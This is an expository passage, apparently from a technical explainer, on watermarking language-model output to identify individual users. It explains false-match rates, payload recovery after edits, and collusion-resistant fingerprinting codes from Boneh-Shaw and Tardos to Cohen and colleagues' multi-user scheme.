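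A match alone isn't enough to accuse anyone, because many keys would produce a predictable text such as "Happy birthday!". The decoder therefore calculates the text's surprisal, which is the sum of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. It identifies a matching user only if the surprisal exceeds ln(N/δ), which is 34.7 in the example. A text with surprisal s has probability e^(−s), which is also the chance that an innocent user's key would have produced the same text. When s exceeds the threshold, this chance is below δ/N.

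Each token adds h to the surprisal on average, so a typical text reaches the threshold after ln(N/δ)/h tokens. Surprisal varies between texts, and many of this length still fall short, so the provider needs somewhat more tokens.

A more obvious approach is to use no threshold and require enough text to bring the expected number of innocent matches below one. A few very predictable texts match many keys, which raises that expected number. On the three language models that Li and colleagues tested, this approach would need about 1.6 times as much text.

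Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, arrive at the same threshold for a different kind of mistake. The guarantee of Li and colleagues protects innocent users when another customer's account produced the text. Huang and colleagues consider unmarked text from any source, such as a letter that a person wrote, and require that the chance of finding a message in it stay below α. With T possible messages, even the best watermark then misses a share of marked texts equal to

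1 − Σ min(α/T, p(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. An output contributes its full probability to the sum only if that probability is no more than α/T, which means a surprisal of at least ln(T/α).

For a yes-or-no watermark, T is 1 and the threshold drops to ln(1/α). With α set to one in a million, the threshold is 13.8 nats, or about 28 tokens at 0.5 nats per token. For texts of about 28 to 70 tokens, the provider could show that its model wrote the text but not for which user.

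Li and colleagues prove that watermarks that shift the model's probabilities can have such a gap too, and that it widens with ln N. They measured it on GPT-2 with the green-list watermark. Detection was almost certain once the text reached about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. Identifying the right user half of the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 tokens with 268 million.

The formula applies only to unedited text. The decoder replays the key token by token, so a single changed word breaks the match, and Li and colleagues leave open how much text a decoder that tolerates edits would need. Their decoder must also try every user's key and needs the model's probabilities, which in a chatbot depend on the prompt. The police have the message but usually not the prompt. A provider that still has the prompt probably also has the reply in its log and can search for it there.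 A practical system will therefore need more than 70 tokens.

### False matches among a billion users

A test that wrongly matches an innocent user once in a million times would produce about 1,200 false matches for every text if it were run against 1.2 billion users. If p is the false-match rate for one user, the chance of at least one false match among N innocent users is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Fernandez and colleagues use this formula to correct their results.

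| False-match rate per user | Average number of innocent users matched | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 million | practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 1,200 | practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0012 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1.2 quadrillion | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |

A provider can't test enough texts to measure a false positive rate as low as one in a quadrillion, so it has to calculate the rate, and the calculation may be wrong. Fernandez and colleagues ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys, compared with about 500 texts in earlier papers, and found far more false positives than the usual formula predicted. One unmarked passage about a genus of insects scored so high that the formula put the odds at 1 in 10²¹. The passage repeated the same few tokens many times, and the formula counted each repetition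 as independent evidence.

With a separate key for each user, this mistake could implicate hundreds of millions of people. For example, a 256-token list might contain the same three-token pattern 60 times. If each key puts a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, the pattern's last token would be green all 60 times for about 300 million of the 1.2 billion users, and never green for the rest. Yet the usual formula would put those 300 million users' odds of scoring that high by chance below one in 100 million. Counting each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once corrects the mistake. With this change and more exact statistics, the false positives in the Wikipedia tests closely matched the predictions.

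Payload designs can also lead investigators to innocent users, because a majority-vote decoder returns a number for any text, even one written by a person. There are 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers. If 1.2 billion of them belong to users, about 28% of human-written letters would lead to a real account. Most texts that an investigator might want to check have no watermark, but Gloaguen and colleagues object that most tests of multi-bit watermarks overlook this problem because researchers run the decoder only on text they know is watermarked.

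*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) suggests putting two marks in the text. The preceding tokens determine whether the next token carries a mark shared by all users or one that identifies the user. The detector uses the shared mark to decide whether the text comes from the model, so the number of users doesn't affect that decision. This prevents the detector from attributing most human-written text to a user. It gives less protection against naming the wrong user when the model wrote the text but the text is too short to identify anyone, because the decoder still picks the highest-scoring user, however weak the evidence.

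Check bits, which are extra bits calculated from the user number, address both problems, because a number that the decoder has misread or made up will rarely have the right ones. Each additional check bit halves the risk of accepting a wrong number. For 1.2 billion users and a risk of one in a million, the payload must be 51 bits instead of 31. This agrees with the formula of Li and colleagues, which gives 34.7 nats, or 50.1 bits.

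The risk applies to each text separately, so a provider that checked a million texts a year could expect up to one false accusation a year. The calculation covers only accidental matches, and somebody who deliberately imitates another user's mark can make false accusations more common than it predicts.

### Tests with longer payloads

*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested payloads of up to 64 bits. It builds on *BiMark* (2025), a watermark that preserves the output distribution on average and writes one bit per token. BiMark adjusts each token's probabilities in ten layers, which split the vocabulary differently but all favor the same bit. WeaveMark divides the layers among several bits. The first layer leaves a clearer trace than the tenth, so WeaveMark shuffles which layers carry which bits. It also adds an error-correcting code that doubles the length of the payload,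 and its decoder gives more weight to a bit decided by a vote of 100 to 0 than to one decided by 100 to 99.

WeaveMark recovered 89.8% of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens, compared with 20.8% for BiMark. Most of the improvement comes from WeaveMark's error-correcting code. When Park and colleagues added the same code to BiMark, it recovered 80.6%.

Without check bits, even a recovery rate of 89.8% would be dangerous. Out of 1,000 marked texts, the decoder would return the wrong number for 102. If the wrong numbers were spread evenly and 1.2 billion of the possible numbers were assigned to users, about 28 of the 102 would belong to innocent users.

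Longer payloads need more text. In another experiment, WeaveMark recovered 57.8% of 48-bit messages and 25.6% of 64-bit messages from 200 tokens, and 96.9% and 89.3% from 500 tokens. The 51 bits needed for 1.2 billion users fall between these two payload sizes, so about 500 tokens, or 375 words, should be enough in at least nine cases out of ten. That length is about seven times the theoretical minimum at 0.5 nats per token, although some of the extra text makes the mark more resistant to editing.

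These recovery rates also come from text that the researchers knew to be marked. When Park and colleagues reserved two of the ten layers for detecting whether text was watermarked, with a false-positive rate of 1%, recovery of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens fell to 71.2%.

The rates would probably be lower for a chatbot. Park and colleagues had the models continue news articles and other texts, which leaves a lot of freedom in word choice. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model trained to follow instructions answer questions, and they used a setting that makes it choose the most likely words more often. This may explain much of the difference between their results and WeaveMark's, but Gloaguen and colleagues published before WeaveMark came out, so there is no direct comparison.

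### After someone edits the text

Ordinary editing quickly damages a payload. Park and colleagues replaced some of the tokens in 200-token texts with synonyms and measured how often the decoder still recovered the whole message.

| Message and method | Unedited | 10% replaced | 20% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, WeaveMark | 96.6% | 86.0% | 44.2% |
| 16 bits, BiMark | 83.0% | 30.7% | 6.6% |
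| 32 bits, WeaveMark | 89.8% | 32.1% | 2.7% |
| 32 bits, BiMark | 20.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

WeaveMark's 86.0% rate is for 16 bits, which can distinguish only 65,536 users. A large chatbot would need 32 bits even without check bits, and at that length the rate is 32.1%.

Swapping in a few synonyms weakens the evidence so much because the software uses the two preceding tokens to choose each split. Replacing one token therefore spoils the evidence from that token and the next two. If someone replaces 20% of the tokens at random, only about half of the positions (0.8³) remain intact.

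A message hidden in text is much easier to recover after edits that leave long passages untouched than after edits that reword the whole text. WeaveMark recovered 98.4% of 16-bit messages after a fifth of the text was cut off, but 36.6% after the text was translated into French and back. The next best method recovered 4.0% after the same translation.

Gloaguen and colleagues got worse results with 32-bit messages in texts of 250 to 350 tokens. Changing 10% of the words prevented every method they tested, including their own, from recovering whole messages. When GPT-5 mini paraphrased the texts, the decoders' accuracy on individual bits was barely above chance.

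A stronger watermark survives more editing but makes the text worse. Qu and colleagues prove that their watermark, with a 20-bit message in a 200-token paragraph, tolerates about 17 edits on average. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the same method, setting every watermark in their tests weak enough to preserve text quality. After 10% of the words were changed, the method recovered only 51% of the bits correctly.

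A damaged user number may still narrow the search. Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme calculates how reliable each bit is, so an investigator can ignore the doubtful ones. If 21 of the 31 bits are reliable, about 570 of the 1.2 billion accounts match them, and the provider could check which of those were active shortly before the victim received the message.

If the provider still has the conversation, searching the log works much better on edited text than decoding the payload. A search can find a long message even after a scammer has changed a quarter of the words, whereas WeaveMark recovered almost no 32-bit payloads from 200-token texts with a fifth of the tokens replaced. The payload is most useful for long, lightly edited messages that the provider has deleted from its log.

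## How can a code catch users who combine their copies?

A hidden user number identifies the source when one customer produced the whole text. If several customers mix their outputs, the decoder reads some bits from one number and some from another, and the result may be the number of a customer who wasn't involved. Cryptographers worked on this problem for pay television and films long before it arose for language models.

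Cohen and colleagues use the example of a distributor that sends a film to reviewers before its release. To find out who leaks it, the distributor makes two versions of every scene, labeled 0 and 1, which look the same to a viewer. Each reviewer gets a different sequence of versions, called a codeword. If a copy appears online, the distributor reads the codeword from it and looks up who received it. Two reviewers can get around this by splicing together scenes from their copies. A fingerprinting code is a set of codewords, one per user, that lets the distributor trace even a spliced copy to someone who helped make it.

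### Pay-television keys

*Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) introduced the problem for pay television. Subscribers need secret keys to decrypt the broadcast, and some subscribers, called traitors, sell their keys to people who build pirate decoders. A single decoder may contain keys from several traitors.

Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* summarizes the simplest solution that Chor and colleagues found. With a million subscribers, up to ten traitors and a one-in-a-thousand risk of error, each subscriber needs about 400 keys, each chosen at random from a separate set of 40. A working pirate decoder needs one key from every set, so if ten traitors supplied the keys, at least one of them supplied 40 or more. An innocent subscriber shares only about ten keys with the decoder by chance, and the probability of sharing 40 is below one in a billion.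 The broadcaster can therefore accuse the subscriber with the most matches.

Making 40 different keys is easy, but making 40 versions of a film scene that all look the same is hard. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, put the practical limit at about 16 versions. In the 1990s, Dan Boneh and James Shaw developed codes that need only two. Naor and Pinkas, in *Threshold Traitor Tracing*, note that Boneh and Shaw's approach has the advantage of tracing the leaked content itself, not only the key that decrypts it.

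### What colluders can change

Boneh and Shaw's codes depend on the marking assumption that colluders can change the code only at positions where their copies differ. If two reviewers have the same version of a scene, they can't learn where the mark is or how to alter it by comparing their copies. The assumption suits films better than chatbot outputs because copies of a film are identical apart from the marks, while two customers of a chatbot receive different texts.

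The feasible set contains every codeword that a group of colluders C can produce under this assumption:

F(C) = { y : at every position i, yᵢ equals the i-th bit of at least one colluder's codeword }

Suppose three reviewers have plain user numbers as their codewords: 01 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 11 for Eva. Ana and Ben differ in both positions, so their feasible set is 00, 01, 10 and 11. If they take the first scene from Ben's copy and the second from Ana's, the leaked film contains 11, and the distributor accuses Eva.

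Different codewords can protect Eva. If Ana gets 100, Ben gets 010 and Eva gets 001, each reviewer has a 1 where the other two have a 0, so no pair can reproduce the third reviewer's codeword. But every pair can produce 000. A distributor who finds 000 knows that at least two of the three colluded, but any one of them might be innocent.

Making the codewords longer does not remove this problem. For any three users, a word can be built by choosing, at each position, the bit that at least two of their codewords share. Every pair of these users includes somebody with that bit, so every pair can produce the word. Peikert, shelat and Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, credit Boneh and Shaw with this majority attack. Because of it, no code with two versions per scene can always identify a colluder with certainty. The distributor has to accept a small chance of error.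 It also has to keep some random choices secret from the users, as *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) explains.

### Boneh and Shaw's code

Boneh and Shaw's basic code sorts the scenes into blocks. Here it is for the three reviewers, with 20 scenes in two blocks of ten:

| Reviewer | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1111111111 | 1111111111 |
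| Ben | 0000000000 | 1111111111 |
| Eva | 0000000000 | 0000000000 |

Before marking the film, the distributor shuffles the 20 positions into a secret order, the same for all three reviewers, so they do not know which scenes belong to which block. When a copy leaks, the distributor undoes the shuffle. A 1 anywhere in block 1 means Ana is guilty, because nobody else has a 1 there. A 0 anywhere in block 2 means Eva is guilty. If the copy has neither, it matches Ben's codeword, and the distributor accuses Ben.

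The distributor makes a mistake only if Ana and Eva produce Ben's codeword. Their copies differ in all 20 scenes, so they would have to guess which ten belong to block 2. Their chance of guessing right is one in 184,756.

With more users, the code has more blocks, and the number of users with a 1 rises by one from each block to the next. Each pair of neighboring blocks therefore differs for only one user. If that user is not among the colluders, they cannot tell the two blocks apart, and the leaked copy will have about the same number of 1s in both. A large jump in the number of 1s between the two blocks is therefore evidence against that user.

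The blocks must be long enough for such a jump to stand out from chance. For n users, the code's length grows with n³ ln(n/ε), where ε is the error probability. For a million users, n³ alone is 10¹⁸. Boneh and Shaw got a shorter code by combining this one with the pay-television scheme and guarding against at most c colluders. Its length grows with c⁴ ln(n/ε) ln(1/ε), so it is practical only for very small groups of colluders. Peikert and colleagues thought file-sharing networks could bring together 100 or more colluders, which would make c⁴ at least 100 million.

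### Tardos's code

In 2003 Gábor Tardos presented a much shorter code, with roughly the square root of the length of Boneh and Shaw's. In *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*, he chose the bits themselves at random instead of shuffling a fixed pattern. The distributor first sets the collusion bound c, the largest number of colluders against which the code guarantees to identify at least one, and then follows four steps:

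1. For each position, choose a secret bias p between 1/(300c) and 1 − 1/(300c). To do this, pick an angle r at random between almost 0 and almost 90 degrees and set p = sin² r. This favors extreme values, and about 41% of positions get a bias below 0.1 or above 0.9.
2. For each user and each position, draw a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. The resulting string is the user's codeword.
3. When a pirated copy turns up, look at the positions where it has a 1. A user who also has a 1 there gets √((1 − p)/p) points, and a user who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)) points.
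4. Add up each user's points and accuse everyone whose score exceeds Z = 20c⌈ln(n/ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

At a position with a bias of 0.1, few users have a 1. If the pirated copy has a 1 there, sharing it is suspicious and adds 3 points to a user's score, while having a 0 subtracts a third of a point. At a bias of 0.9, almost everybody has a 1, so a user who shares it gains only a third of a point, while a user with a 0 loses 3 points.

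These points average zero for an innocent user, whose bits had no influence on the copy. At a bias of 0.1, for example, the average is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0, and the same holds for every other bias. Chance still moves the score up or down, with a variance of 1 per counted position. Tardos's formula requires 8,400 positions for two colluders among a million users, so the standard deviation is at most √8,400, or about 92 points, and the threshold is 840.

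### Why the colluders' scores rise

The secret biases stop the colluders from hiding. If the distributor used fair coins instead, three colluders could always pick the version that only one of them has in scenes where their copies differ. Each colluder's bits would then match the pirated copy half the time, just like an innocent user's, however long the film was. With a bias of 0.9, all three have a 1 at 73% of positions, and under the marking assumption they must leave it in the pirated copy.

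Where two colluders' copies differ, they can choose whether to use the 1 or the 0. At a bias of 0.1, using the 1 gives one colluder 3 points and takes a third of a point from the other, so their joint score rises by 2.67. At a bias of 0.9, the same choice lowers their joint score by 2.67. They could keep their score down by using the 1 only where the bias is high, but the biases are secret. Their copies are equally likely to differ at either bias, so the gains and losses cancel on average whatever they choose.

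Where both have a 1, however, they have no choice. At a bias of 0.9, this happens at 81% of positions, and each one adds two thirds of a point to their joint score. At 0.1, it happens at only 1% of positions, but each one adds 6 points. Nothing offsets these points, so the joint score keeps rising.

A larger group can estimate a position's bias from how many members have a 1. Tardos's distribution of biases cancels this advantage too. If x of the c colluders have a 1 and the group puts a 1 in the copy, their joint score at that position changes by

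s = x√((1 − p)/p) − (c − x)√(p/(1 − p))

The probability of a particular pattern with x ones is pˣ(1 − p)^(c−x), and the density of the biases, leaving out the small cutoff at both ends, is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))). Multiplying all three gives

(1/π) · d/dp [pˣ(1 − p)^(c−x)]

Integrating this from 0 to 1 averages it over the biases. When some colluders have a 1 and others a 0, the expression in square brackets is 0 at both ends, so the integral is 0. In that case, using the 1 leaves the joint score unchanged on average, and using the 0 never changes it. When all c colluders have a 1, the expression is pᶜ, which rises from 0 to 1, and the integral is 1/π. The colluders' joint score therefore grows by about 1/π, or 0.32 points, per position, however they mix their copies.

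With 8,400 positions, two colluders together score about 2,670 points. One of them must have at least half of that, about 1,340, which is well above the threshold of 840.

### How long the code must be

Tardos set the length at

m = 100c²⌈ln(n/ε)⌉

Blayer and Tassa give the constant as 100, as do Škorić and colleagues. For a million users and an ε of one in a thousand, ln(n/ε) is 20.7, which rounds up to 21. The code then needs 8,400 bits for two colluders, 210,000 for ten and 21 million for 100.

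The square comes from dividing the joint score among the colluders. If c colluders share it equally, each gets about m/(πc) points. An innocent user's score varies by up to √m, and if it follows a bell curve, the chance that it exceeds √(2m ln(n/ε)) is below ε/n. The colluders' scores stand out once

m/(πc) = √(2m ln(n/ε)), or m = 2π²c² ln(n/ε)

Doubling the number of colluders therefore quadruples the number of positions needed. The constant here is 2π², or about 19.7, much lower than Tardos's 100. Škorić and colleagues got the same figure by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. They do so only approximately, so a strict proof needs more positions.

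Blayer and Tassa reduced the proven constant to about a quarter of Tardos's by allowing the distributor to miss the colluders more often. Colluders tend to leak again, so even a distributor who misses them three times out of four would catch one after four leaks on average. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, a constant below 8 was usually enough.

Later work also scored the positions where the pirated copy has a 0, which Tardos had ignored. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, combined this scoring with a tighter proof. They showed that a constant of 23.79 is enough for any group of two or more colluders, and that the constant needed falls toward 4.93 as the group grows. Tardos's own proof covers only groups of seven or more, according to Škorić and colleagues.

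These codes are long in practice, especially for video. Škorić and colleagues report that a typical system can reliably read about seven bits per minute of video.

| Colluders | Bits, Tardos | Bits, Laarhoven and de Weger's 23.79 | Video needed for Tardos's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,400 | about 2,000 | 20 hours |
| 10 | 210,000 | about 49,000 | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 21 million | about 4.9 million | 5.7 years |

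A two-hour film has room for only 840 bits. A distributor with a million customers would need to use a shorter code than these proofs allow or combine evidence from several leaked films.

Tardos proved that the length of any such code must grow at least in proportion to c² ln(n/ε), so only a smaller constant can make the codes shorter. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) reports that for large groups the constant cannot be lower than 2, and *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) describes a way of scoring users that reaches this limit. For 100 colluders, a constant of 2 gives about 414,000 bits, or 41 days of video.

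Peikert and colleagues had proved a similar lower bound for a limited class of codes, and their argument shows why colluders can make the required length grow with c². Suppose 100 of 101 users collude and, at some positions, only one of the 101 has a 1. The group puts a 1 in its copy at only about one in 5,000 of these positions if that user is a colluder, and at none of them if that user is the innocent one. The distributor therefore has to examine thousands of these positions to tell the two cases apart. In general, the colluders can use the 1 with probability of about 2/c², so the number of positions needed grows with c².

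### Why the guarantee covers only one colluder

No code is guaranteed to identify more than one colluder, because the group can always leak one member's copy unchanged. If Ana and Ben compare their films and release Ana's, nothing in the leaked film depends on Ben's codeword. Under Tardos's scoring, Ana gets the whole joint score of about 2,670 points, and Ben's score averages zero. If they mix their copies evenly, both scores will probably exceed the threshold and the distributor can name both people, but the colluders decide how evenly to mix.

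A group larger than the distributor planned for can escape altogether. In a code designed for ten colluders, the joint score is about 66,800 points and the threshold for accusation is 4,200. Ten colluders who share the score equally get about 6,700 each. With 16 colluders, the average falls just below the threshold, and with 30 it is about 2,200, so the distributor will probably accuse nobody.

Innocent users remain protected even when more than c users collude. In Blayer and Tassa's account of Tardos's proof, the distributor is sure to catch at least one colluder, up to the chosen error rate, only if there are at most c of them, but the limit on false accusations applies to groups of any size. This is because an innocent user's codeword is independent of the colluders' copy, no matter how many of them helped make it. Lowering the threshold to catch a larger group would weaken this protection.

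Laarhoven and de Weger point out that the number of colluders means the number of copies, so one person with ten differently marked copies counts as ten colluders. If a distributor lets people sign up repeatedly under false names, a single leaker may count as a large group.

### Damaged and blended copies

The proofs also assume that the distributor can read the code wherever the colluders' copies agree. Cropping or heavy compression could erase some of those bits. Cohen and colleagues note that Tardos's code does not tolerate deliberate erasures. A later code by Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery tolerates the loss of a fraction δ of the bits. Its length grows with (c log c)² log n/(1 − δ), but Cohen and colleagues warn that the constants are very large.

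Colluders can also blend their copies instead of splicing them. A picture consists of numbers for the brightness and color of each pixel, so several people can average their versions, as they could with a model's weights. Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025), in *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, explain that averaging appeals to colluders because everyone takes the same risk, each person's mark gets weaker as the group grows, and the blend, being closer to the original, can look better than any marked copy.

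The distributor can represent each bit of the code by a faint noise pattern spread over a whole picture. A user's copy contains the pattern only if their code has a 1 at that position. Users can share patterns in different combinations, so the distributor does not need a new one for every user. With the codes in *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* (2003), the number of patterns grows with the square root of the number of users, so 100 times as many users need about ten times as many patterns.

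Equal averaging can give the distributor more information than splicing does. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, five users have the codewords 0110, 0100, 0011, 1001 and 0000, where each digit marks whether a user's copy contains one of four patterns. If the first three users average their copies, the distributor subtracts the original picture and finds the patterns at strengths of 0, ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓. Assuming at most three colluders, a strength of ⅓ means there were exactly three. The first pattern is missing, which rules out the fourth user. Only the third of the remaining users has the fourth pattern, so that user is guilty.

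The distributor then subtracts the third user's contribution. The two remaining colluders must both have the second pattern, which rules out the fifth user and leaves the first and second. This identifies all three colluders, because equal averaging leaves a trace of everyone who took part. If the same three users could choose each bit separately, as reviewers can with film scenes, they could produce 0000 and frame the fifth user. The guarantee for averaged pictures therefore holds only if the colluders blend their whole copies in equal shares.

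## Does collusion resistance work for chatbot text?

Two scammers with separate chatbot accounts could combine passages from both accounts into one love letter. Cohen and colleagues designed a watermark that should still lead to at least one of the accounts. It gives each user a codeword from a fingerprinting code and writes it into the user's text, one bit per passage. They first released their paper, *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users*, in 2024 and presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025.

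### Two keys for every position

The scheme builds on a zero-bit watermark, which gives only a yes-or-no result for each key. For a code with L positions, the provider generates 2L secret keys. Each position i has one key for a 0, written k(i, 0), and another for a 1, written k(i, 1). The provider has the same set of keys for all users, and a user's codeword determines which L of them it uses for that user.

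While the model writes, the software divides the answer into blocks. A block ends once it contains enough entropy for a detector to recognize the mark in that block alone, so predictable text has longer blocks. For each block, the software does three things:

1. It picks one of the L positions at random. Call it i.
2. It looks up b, the i-th bit of the user's codeword.
3. It generates the block with the zero-bit watermark, using the key k(i, b).

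Suppose Ana's codeword is 011 and Ben's is 001. When the software picks position 2, it marks Ana's block with k(2, 1) and Ben's with k(2, 0). At position 1 both users get k(1, 0), and at position 3 both get k(3, 1).

To read a suspicious text, the provider runs the detector with all 2L keys. If only k(i, 0) matches somewhere in the text, the i-th bit is 0, and if only k(i, 1) matches, it is 1. If neither matches, the position stays blank. In a letter made from Ana's and Ben's passages, both k(2, 0) and k(2, 1) may match. The provider can then use either bit, because each comes from a contributor, and the double match also shows that the letter has more than one source. In a spliced film, one version of a scene replaces the other, so there is no double match.

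The provider then gives the string of bits and blanks to the code's tracing algorithm, which scores every user. For a fixed number of colluders, the length of the code grows with log n, where n is the number of users. Checking whether the model wrote any of the text therefore takes time proportional to log n. Tracing colluders takes time proportional to n log n, because the algorithm compares the extracted string with each of the n users' codewords.

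With a separate key for each user, even the first check takes time proportional to n. For 1.2 billion users and up to two colluders, Tardos's formula gives a code of 11,200 positions, which requires 22,400 keys. If each key takes the same amount of work, searching a 200-token message, which took 40 minutes with 1.2 billion keys, would take about a twentieth of a second with 22,400.

### Users who ask more than once

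Earlier watermarks were proven to survive editing only in "the narrow case where someone prompts the language model just once", according to Gabe Schoenbach, quoted in University of Chicago's *Assistant Professor Aloni Cohen*. Ordinary users ask again, change their request after seeing the answer, and combine parts of several answers. Cohen and colleagues call this adaptive prompting. A watermark is adaptively robust if its guarantee still holds for text assembled this way.

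A guarantee that a watermark is robust for one prompt does not automatically extend to several. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example by Cohen and colleagues of a chatbot that watermarks its answers unless the prompt already contains watermarked text. A user who sends only one prompt has no watermarked text to include, so the chatbot is as robust as any other on a single-prompt test. But the user can then paste the first answer into a second prompt and get an unmarked reply.

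The scheme also needs its zero-bit watermark to be undetectable, meaning that nobody without the keys can tell the marked model from the unmarked one with any realistic amount of computing, however many questions they ask. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) warns that many watermarks guarantee only the weaker property that a single answer has the same probabilities as it would without the mark. In the one-round tournament between "overcast" and "grey", for example, one answer reveals nothing, but if the key favors "overcast" after a certain four tokens, it does so every time. A user who requested the same sentence 1,000 times would get "overcast" about 750 times, compared with about 500 times from the unmarked model.

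Cohen and colleagues use an earlier watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir that avoids this repetition. The model writes the opening of each block with ordinary random numbers. Once the opening is so improbable that it will practically never occur again, the software uses it and the key to calculate fresh random numbers for the rest of the block. The detector needs the opening to repeat the calculation, so the mark is sensitive to small changes in the opening.

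### Approximating enough blocks

Researchers had described robustness in different ways, for example as surviving a certain number of changed words or as needing one long unedited passage. Cohen and colleagues replaced these descriptions with a single condition, that the text "approximates enough blocks" of the model's output. Applying the condition means specifying, for each watermark, how close a passage has to be to an original block to count as approximating it and how many blocks the text has to approximate. The blocks may come from different answers and different accounts, and their order doesn't matter.

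One complete block is enough for simple detection. But an excerpt longer than a block may not contain a complete one, because the blocks cannot overlap, as Song and Shahabi point out. If each block is 50 tokens long, for example, a 98-token excerpt could consist of the last 49 tokens of one block and the first 49 of the next.

Short chat messages are a bigger problem for the romance scam. A reply of 20 or 30 tokens ends before the first block is complete, so it contributes nothing. Even hundreds of pages of a victim's chat history could contain no blocks that count.

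How much editing a block can survive depends on the zero-bit watermark. Cohen and colleagues proved that the watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir is adaptively robust, but Alrabiah and colleagues note that the proof covers only a very low error rate, inversely proportional to the security parameter λ. A larger λ makes failures and successful attacks less likely, and 128 is a common choice. At that value, the proof covers an error rate on the order of one in a hundred, far lower than the rate a scammer causes by rewording a few sentences.

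Later watermarks do better, at least in theory. They use pseudorandom codes, which are strings of bits that look random without the key but that the key's owner can recognize even after many bits have changed. Cohen and colleagues had conjectured that one such code is adaptively robust. Alrabiah and colleagues proved it for a slightly modified version, which the detector can recognize as long as somewhat fewer than half of the bits are wrong. Some bits are already wrong before anyone edits the text, because a model can follow the string only where it has a choice of words. The proof also covers only replaced bits, so it doesn't apply when someone deletes a word, which shifts all the bits after it.

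*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) presents the first undetectable text watermark that survives a constant rate of insertions, deletions and replacements in text with realistic entropy. The edit rate it provably tolerates is roughly proportional to α⁷, where α is the entropy per token, so halving the entropy cuts the guaranteed tolerance by a factor of about 128. Its undetectability depends on a new mathematical conjecture. According to the University of Chicago, the multi-user scheme treats the zero-bit watermark as an interchangeable part, so it should benefit from such improvements.

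### Why colluders cannot invent a bit

Ana and Ben both have a 0 at position 1. The extracted codeword could have a 1 there only if the detector found a block marked with k(1, 1). The provider never used that key for either of them, so their text is independent of it, however they mixed their passages. A watermark is sound if text written independently of a key almost never matches that key. With a sound watermark, then, every bit the provider reads almost certainly matches at least one colluder's codeword at that position. For the film codes this was an assumption about what leakers can do, but here it follows from the secrecy of the keys.

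The colluders can still leave positions blank by throwing blocks away, but the proof uses undetectability to limit this. If Ana and Ben could recognize which position each block encodes, they could keep only the blocks for 100 of the positions. Their text might contain thousands of blocks but leave nearly all of a long codeword blank. With an undetectable watermark, their answers look the same as answers from an unmarked model, which contain no information about the positions, so the positions in the blocks they keep are effectively random.

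The argument depends on the colluders using text only from their own accounts. If Ana adds a paragraph that Eva generated and posted online, Eva's codeword is in the mixture too, and tracing may identify Eva. That result is mathematically correct, because Eva's account did produce part of the text. Song and Shahabi make a related criticism of the usual definition of soundness, which covers only text that somebody wrote independently of the key, even though people can hardly avoid all contact with AI-written text.

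Together, these two steps give the main theorem. Suppose that at most c accounts collude and that their text approximates on the order of

c² log²(c) log(n) λ

blocks. Tracing then names at least one of the colluding accounts, except with negligible probability, and the risk of naming an innocent one is also negligible. The c² is the same factor as in Tardos's code, and log²(c) is the price of a code that tolerates blanks. Going from ten colluders to 100 multiplies the number of blocks by 400, while going from a million users to a billion increases it by only half.

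### The last few positions cost the most

Each block lands on one of L positions at random. Nearly every early block lands on an empty position, but as the positions fill up, most blocks land on ones that are already filled. When only one of 8,400 positions is still empty, filling it takes another 8,400 blocks on average.

After k balls, a given bin is still empty with probability (1 − 1/L)ᵏ, which is close to e^(−k/L). If the code can tolerate a share δ of blank positions, the text needs about

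k = L ln(1/δ)

blocks. The 8,400-position code, which Tardos's formula gives for two colluders among a million users, shows how much this matters. The last column assumes 50 tokens per block.

| Blank positions | Blocks needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 80,800 | 4.0 million |
| 1% | about 38,700 | 1.9 million |
| 10% | about 19,300 | 970,000 |
| 50% | about 5,800 | 290,000 |

Leaving half of the positions blank shortens the text by a factor of 14. Chance has little effect on the result, because about 160 more blocks raise the probability of filling half of the positions from about 50% to 99.9%. But even 290,000 tokens is about 218,000 words, slightly longer than *Moby-Dick*.

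The real requirement is higher, because a code that still works with half its positions blank has to be longer. In Tardos's code, the distributor draws every position independently, so a random half of a 16,800-position code is as good as a complete 8,400-position code. Filling half of the 16,800 positions takes about 11,600 blocks, or 580,000 tokens, which is still a seventh of what the 8,400-position code needs when every position has to be filled.

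Better codes need less text. With Laarhoven and de Weger's constant, about 2,000 positions are enough for two colluders. Doubling this to allow for the blanks gives 4,000 positions, which requires about 2,800 blocks, or 140,000 tokens, roughly the length of an ordinary novel. For ten colluders, the same calculation gives 3.4 million tokens.

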